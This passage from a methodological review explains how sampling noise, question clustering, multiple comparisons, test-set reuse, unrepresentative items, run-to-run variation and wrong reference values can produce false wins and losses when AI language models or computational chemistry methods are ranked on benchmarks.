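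Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes some, but not necessarily all, of this shared difficulty. Kotawala examined the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of adjacent models, the test was too small to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size observed. After allowing for the clustering of questions by subject, it was too small for six of the pairs.

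The bootstrap can handle clusters if the analyst resamples whole clusters instead of single items. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that does this. For DROP, each resample would contain 588 passages, with all of their questions and both models' answers.

### Comparing many models

Testing many pairs at the 5% level makes at least one false alarm much more likely. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ significantly. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, lowered this rate to 4%.

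Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without the correction, and three did with it. The correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.33%, so keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given difference takes about 1.8 times as many questions.

Chandrahas applied a similar correction to the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, an older test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. Only total accuracies were available, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. Comparing the models' answers question by question might have shown that some of these three gaps were significant.

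### Reusing the same test set

Developers often use one test set to decide on a long series of changes. They keep a change if the score improves, then use the result to choose what to try next. Correcting for the number of tests is not enough, because later changes depend on earlier results from the same items. A change can improve the score because it suits those items by chance.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes a method called REUSE for AI agents that modify themselves in this way. In each round, the agent proposes up to K changes, and REUSE compares each with the current version using a sign test on the flips. It reports to the agent only which change it accepted, if any, and not the scores. The test items can then influence later proposals only through the earlier decisions, so REUSE can count every possible sequence of decisions and divide a total error budget among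 them.

This makes the requirements increasingly strict. With a total budget of 5% and eight proposals per round, each proposal in the first round has a budget of 0.16%, and meeting it requires at least ten positive flips and no negative ones. By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, the budget is about two in a billion, and meeting it requires at least 29 positive flips and no negative ones.

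The researchers tested REUSE on programs that predict which kind of tree covers a piece of land. Each run had 200 rounds, and they measured the true effect of every accepted change on 50,000 separate items. These are the results for 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 items:

| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | False improvements, all runs | True final improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
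| Highest score, if above the current one | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04(8) |
| 5% test for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5(2) |
| 5% divided equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4(4) |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0(3) |

Nearly a fifth of the changes accepted under the first rule were not real improvements, but they did little lasting harm in this experiment, since the final program was as good as the one REUSE produced. However, they made the reported progress less reliable, because the reused test set overstated the final improvement by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. Dividing the budget equally also prevented false improvements but blocked many real ones. REUSE allows a larger share of the budget for early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

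Reusing a test set may do less harm when the competing models are similar. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that models trained for the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, which leaves less room to exploit chance differences. Responding only to clear improvements on the previous best score also helps. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that this protection can weaken when a leaderboard reports several criteria, because a model can then be best in many different ways.

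### Test items unlike the user's cases

Testing more items reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but not the error from testing the wrong kind of item. On the 471 solids, mBJ's loss share against LDA was 15%, with a standard error of about two percentage points, yet mBJ lost on none of the 36 nitrides. If the true loss share for nitrides were also 15%, the probability of no losses on the 34 untied compounds would be about 0.4%, assuming independence. The small standard error applies to the loss share for that mixture of solids, and the share for nitrides may well be different.

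Weymuth and Reiher (2022), in *The Transferability Limits of Static Benchmarks*, studied this problem with one of the largest data sets in the field, which has 4,986 items from 84 smaller sets and covers many kinds of energy. They used the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight than the MAE does. Removing each functional's own ten worst items lowered this error by 17% for PBE and by 31% for the more accurate B97M-rV. When they instead removed PBE's ten worst items for every functional, B97M-rV rose from 31st place to 10th and LC-VV10 rose from 150th to 93rd.

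Weymuth and Reiher acknowledge that removing the worst items on purpose is an extreme test. But they reply that whoever assembled the data could have left such items out by accident, and that other difficult items may already be missing because nobody has reliable reference values for them. The bootstrap is unlikely to reveal this problem, because only about one draw in 22,000 would omit all ten items, and no draw can include a kind of molecule that the data set lacks. This data set contains no transition metals, for example, and more than 80% of its atoms are hydrogen or carbon.

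A larger or more varied set would not fully solve the problem, because a method's errors differ between kinds of molecule even for the same property. The overall average error is then too high for some kinds and too low for others. Sets of deliberately difficult reactions have the same limitation, since a method may do much better on the ordinary reactions a user studies.

Weymuth and Reiher recommend calculating accurate reference values for the molecules a chemist is studying, and adding more as the study moves on to new molecules. These calculations take a lot of computing time, so they suggest training a model on a small number of them to predict the errors on other molecules. The model must also estimate its own uncertainty, so that the chemist knows when to calculate another reference value.

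A test set of this kind is more relevant to the user but usually small. If a chemist tests 20 relevant compounds and the new method loses on none of them, its true share of losses could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

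## How noisy answers and uncertain reference values create false wins and losses

Even a large, relevant test set can give the wrong number of wins, because scores on individual items may be uncertain. A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and a measured band gap can be off by more than the difference between two methods' errors. Some wins and losses then come from chance or a wrong reference value rather than a difference between the methods.

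### Noise adds to both sides of the split

Suppose the paired difference we observe on each item is the true difference plus random noise that averages zero. Over many items the noise cancels, so it does not bias the MAE difference. But it does not cancel in the win and loss terms, because each includes only differences with one sign. If two equally good methods appear to differ by −1 on one item and +1 on another, the average is zero, but the table shows a win of 1 and a loss of 1.

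Now take two equally good methods whose paired differences are nothing but normal noise with a standard deviation of σ. Half of the differences are negative, so the SIP is 0.5. As with normally distributed errors, the average size is about 0.80σ, and it is the same on both sides of zero. The mean gain is therefore −0.80σ and the mean loss is 0.80σ:

0.5 × (−0.80σ) + 0.5 × 0.80σ = 0

Doubling the noise doubles the mean gain and the mean loss, while the MAE difference stays at zero.

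Noise can also hide a consistent improvement. In the next table, A's error is really smaller than B's by 1 on every item:

| Standard deviation of the noise | SIP | Mean gain | Loss share | Mean loss | MAE difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | – | −1 |
| 1 | 0.84 | −1.29 | 0.16 | 0.53 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −2.02 | 0.31 | 1.28 | −1 |

At the highest noise level, a user would see a 31% risk of a worse result when the true risk is zero. Adding test items would not correct this error, because it would only make the 31% estimate more precise.

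### Comparing a model with itself

Suppose a language model has a pass probability of 0.5 on 20% of the items and always gives the same result on the rest. We run it twice and treat the second run as a new model. On each uncertain item, the chance of a positive flip (wrong, then right) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of a negative flip (right, then wrong) is the same. The comparison therefore shows, on average, positive flips on 5% of all items and negative flips on another 5%, although the model is the same. For any model, the expected share of flips in each direction is the average of p × (1 − p) over the items, where p is the pass probability on each item.

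Selecting items by their first result makes this worse. Suppose a model always gets 40% of the items right, always gets 40% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the rest, so its accuracy is 50%. If a customer keeps only the items the model got right the first time, on average 10% of them will fail the second time and none can improve. Part of any negative flip rate among items that the old model got right can come from this effect.

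Real models give different results on repeated runs at about this rate. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests AI agents on web development, with and without a simulated user who gives feedback only after a first attempt has failed. The first attempts should therefore have the same results in both versions. But the result changed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for M2.7 and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for GLM-5, even though both models ran at temperature 0, which should make a model choose the most probable next word every time.

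Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers, partly because computers that add numbers in a different order round them differently. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), this made the same model's outputs on two computers diverge after a few hundred words or word fragments. At a temperature of 0.7, which deliberately adds variety, the model's two runs disagreed on 9 of 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study of older models that found lower rates, with GPT-3.5 disagreeing with itself 2.8% of the time and GPT-4 7.0% of the time.

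The grader can also add noise. Many tests use another language model to judge which of two answers is better. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran one such judge ten times on the same answers, at temperature 0 and without changing its version. Any two runs disagreed on about 5% of the verdicts. The disagreements came from about one eighth of the comparisons, so most verdicts were stable and a few were close to random.

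### Variation between questions and between answers

Wang divides the variance of a model's scores (the square of their standard deviation) into two parts:

**total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers**

The first part is the variance of the pass probabilities, which reflects differences in question difficulty. The second is the variance of repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. On a right-or-wrong test, this second part equals the average of p × (1 − p), which is the expected share of flips in each direction when a model is compared with itself. In the example with 50% accuracy, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.20 comes from differences between questions and 0.05 from differences between repeated answers.

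Pairing reduces the first part, while averaging several answers to each question reduces the second. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for two typical models with an accuracy of about 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
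| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Each step addresses only one source of noise, so the large improvement requires both. In most of the tests Wang examined, variation between answers was the larger part of the noise that remained after pairing.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They estimated that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%, and for any model's score by at most 23%. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so there was little variation to average away.

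The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' estimate is for a single model's score, which still includes all the variation in question difficulty. In the example with 50% accuracy, unlimited repetition lowers the variance of a single model's scores from 0.25 to 0.20, which narrows the interval by 11%. When we compare the model with itself, question difficulty cancels, and the paired differences have a variance of 0.10. All of that variance comes from variation between answers, so unlimited repetition can reduce it to zero.

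Repetition makes false wins smaller, but it does not make them rarer. The next table shows what happens on items where both models have a pass probability of 0.5:

| Runs per model | Items the new model appears to win | Mean gain | Items that appear to change by at least 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 41% | −0.21 | 50% |
| 50 | 46% | −0.09 | 6% |

The share of false wins rises because exact ties become less common. Anyone who counts wins from repeated runs therefore needs to ignore differences below a threshold that suits the number of runs. A threshold of 20 points works fairly well with the 50 runs in Xu and Wu's study of GPT models, which also required statistical significance, but it would remove few false wins with ten runs.

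### Ten runs on 2,000 questions

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for real changes in two updates of small open models, from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to 3. Each model answered each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Cacioli borrowed a rule that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. The rule divides the change in a score by the standard error of that change and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

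| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The Llama shares are uncertain because the paper also reports 321 improved and 270 worsened questions, which would be 16.1% and 13.5% of the total.

For Llama, Cacioli then checked whether a single run of each version at temperature 0 would have found these changes. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). They also flagged 329 changes, of which 83 (25%) were not reliable. Not every disagreement is a mistake, because the ten runs used a temperature of 0.7. If the pass probability at that temperature rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the model's most probable answer may well be correct both times, and someone using the model at temperature 0 would notice no difference.

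The rule probably counts some noise as reliable change. It uses the same standard error for every question in an update, and for both updates a change of two correct answers out of ten counted as reliable. A question with a pass probability of 0.5 under both versions would change by at least two answers half the time. But many of the changes were too large to be noise. At least half of Qwen's reliable changes were of nine or ten answers out of ten, which would happen by chance on such a question only about four times in 100,000.

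Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes would appear if the version made no difference. Qwen's 306 improvements narrowly exceeded 299, the level that only 5% of the shuffles passed, while its 254 deteriorations fell below it. This does not show that the deteriorations were noise, because 299 is almost exactly the limit we would get by keeping all 560 changes and reversing their directions at random. Such a test can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not whether either group is larger than noise would produce. Llama's 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceeded its limit of 229, but that limit fits a total of about 425 changes, not 591, so the comparison is unreliable.

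The results by subject are better evidence of real losses, because random variation between answers would not favour particular subjects. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three.

### When the reference value decides the winner

A density functional gives the same answer every time, but its wins and losses can still be false if the reference value is wrong. Suppose method A predicts a band gap of 1.0 eV and method B predicts 1.6 eV:

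| Reference value | A's absolute error | B's absolute error | Paired difference | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 eV | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | A |
| 1.4 eV | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | B |

Moving the reference by 0.2 eV changes the paired difference by 0.4 eV, because one error grows while the other shrinks by the same amount. The winner changes when the reference passes 1.3 eV, the midpoint between the two predictions. If B had predicted 0.6 eV instead, both predictions would be below both reference values, and A would win by 0.4 eV with either one.

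Pernot and Savin draw an orange band on their graphs of paired differences to help readers judge which differences are large enough to matter. The researchers who compiled the 471 band gaps put the uncertainty of the measured values at a few tenths of an electronvolt, and Pernot and Savin drew the band for 0.2 eV. A win or loss inside the band is too small to mean much. One slightly outside it could also be false, since an error of 0.2 eV in the reference can change a paired difference by up to 0.4 eV. The average win and loss of mBJ against HSE06, 0.28 and 0.25 eV, are both within that limit, while its average win against LDA, about 0.86 eV, is well beyond it.

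Random errors in the references can also bias the MAE difference, unlike zero-mean noise in the paired differences. They add the same amount to the variance of every method's errors, which raises the MAE most for the most accurate methods. Suppose two methods' errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.2 eV, and the references have an independent uncertainty of 0.4 eV. The observed standard deviations are then 0.5 and 1.26 eV. The MAEs rise from 0.24 and 0.96 eV to 0.40 and 1.01 eV, so the better method's lead shrinks from 0.72 to 0.61 eV.

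An incorrect reference can also reward the wrong model in AI tests. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took its reference answers from prize-winning entries in mathematics contests. One problem asked how fast the head of a dragon in a traditional dance could move without any part of the dragon exceeding 2 m/s. The original reference answer was not feasible, but the models' answers were right. If answers had been scored by their closeness to that reference, a model that made the same mistake would have beaten the models that were right. Wu and colleagues corrected the reference before ranking the models.

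Such errors can be common among the items that strong models appear to fail. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had 152 apparent model errors on three physics tests examined by experts, who attributed 148 of them to the test or its grader. If two models both answer a question correctly but the reference is wrong, they still tie, so the error lowers both scores without creating a false win. That may be why rankings are sometimes more robust than scores. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared 103 image models before and after correcting the labels in a difficult test. The corrections changed the order of the models less than their accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.90, so about 5% of model pairs changed places if there were no ties.

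### Replacing measured polarizabilities with calculated ones

Uncertain reference values can matter a lot when methods are close, as in the polarizability data. The measured values for the 135 molecules have uncertainties between 0.09% and 12.4%, with a median of 1.7%. The average paired difference between LC-τHCTH and M11, two of the four leading methods, is about 1.3 percentage points. Measurement errors could therefore have decided many of the wins and losses between them. Thakkar and Wu thought 32 of the molecules needed new measurements.

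Pernot and Savin repeated the comparison with the same seven methods on a similar set of 145 molecules, but used reference values from CCSD(T) calculations instead of measurements. The four leading methods had been too close to separate with the measured values. With the calculated values, MP2 came out ahead of all the others and the whole ranking was much more certain.

This does not prove that MP2 predicts real polarizabilities best. The two sets contain different molecules, and MP2 and CCSD(T) are related methods that may share some errors. Pernot and Savin conclude only that MP2 is the better substitute for CCSD(T) calculations and that LC-τHCTH seems better at predicting measured values, possibly because some of those values are wrong.

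Large errors in a few reference values affect Q95 most. When Pernot and Savin removed the eight outliers from the measured set, the ranking by MAE barely changed, but in the ranking by Q95, M11 fell from first to last and MP2 rose to first. The Q95 values had already been too close to rank, so almost any change to the data could have reordered them.

Changing the reference values does not always change the ranking. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) tested how well machine learning models identify stable crystals, using two databases of calculated energies as references. Every model scored worse against the more complete database, but their order stayed the same.

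### Reducing false wins and losses

Repeated runs help only when the answers vary. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs per problem to find out how much the answers vary, then using the rest of the budget for new problems. Cacioli recommends at least three runs, which is enough to tell questions that a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. But three runs are too few to judge a change on one question, because even a change from zero correct answers out of three to three out of three has a p-value of 10%.

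With enough runs, however, any difference becomes significant. Wang gives the example of two models with pass probabilities of 60% and 61% on every question. The second would eventually win every item, but few users would care. Users therefore need to decide how large a difference matters, preferably before seeing the results.

Kaplan did this in a study of ways to make language models cheaper to run. An AI judge rated answers on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan decided in advance that an average difference below 0.3 points was too small to matter. A modified model counted as equivalent to the original only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference was within 0.3 points of zero. This is stricter than only requiring that the difference not be significant, because a small test can miss a real difference. The model passed when its internal numbers were stored with 4 bits instead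 of 16, but failed with 3 bits, which lowered the ratings by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 points on multi-step mathematics. However, a limit on the average difference does not rule out large losses on single items. A minimum difference per item also has no effect on single right-or-wrong answers, because every change between right and wrong has a size of 1.

Comparing the old model with itself gives a baseline for how many flips to expect from noise. Kaplan ran the original model twice on 220 prompts and found an average difference of −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. Kaplan also included a faster way of running the model that should, mathematically, give answers of the same quality, so any clear difference would point to a fault in the experiment. This check exposed two faults during development.

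An update can change how much the answers vary, so we cannot subtract the baseline from its results. Suppose the old model has a pass probability of 0.5 on 20% of the items, and the new model always gets those items right but is otherwise the same. One run of each model would show 10% positive flips and no negative ones. Subtracting the baseline of 5% would give −5% negative flips, which is impossible. Estimating both models' pass probabilities from repeated runs avoids this problem.

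The corresponding baseline for reference values is the disagreement between two independent sources. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) tested 14 machine learning models against AFLOW, a database of calculated crystal energies. AFLOW differed from two similar databases by 6 to 8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom for a typical alloy, but by 16 to 30 meV on average because a few differences were very large. The best model, eqV2, agreed with AFLOW about as closely as one of the other databases did. A model with an even lower error against AFLOW might only be reproducing AFLOW's particular settings more closely.

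Even a lead clearly larger than the sampling error may come from something other than a more accurate model. eqV2's error was 7 meV per atom lower than that of the next model, eSEN, and no model's confidence interval was wider than ±2 meV. But eqV2 had barely moved the atoms from their positions in AFLOW, while the other models had shifted them before calculating the energy. When Hart and Pursley compared the models with the atoms in the same positions, the lead fell to 0.4 meV.
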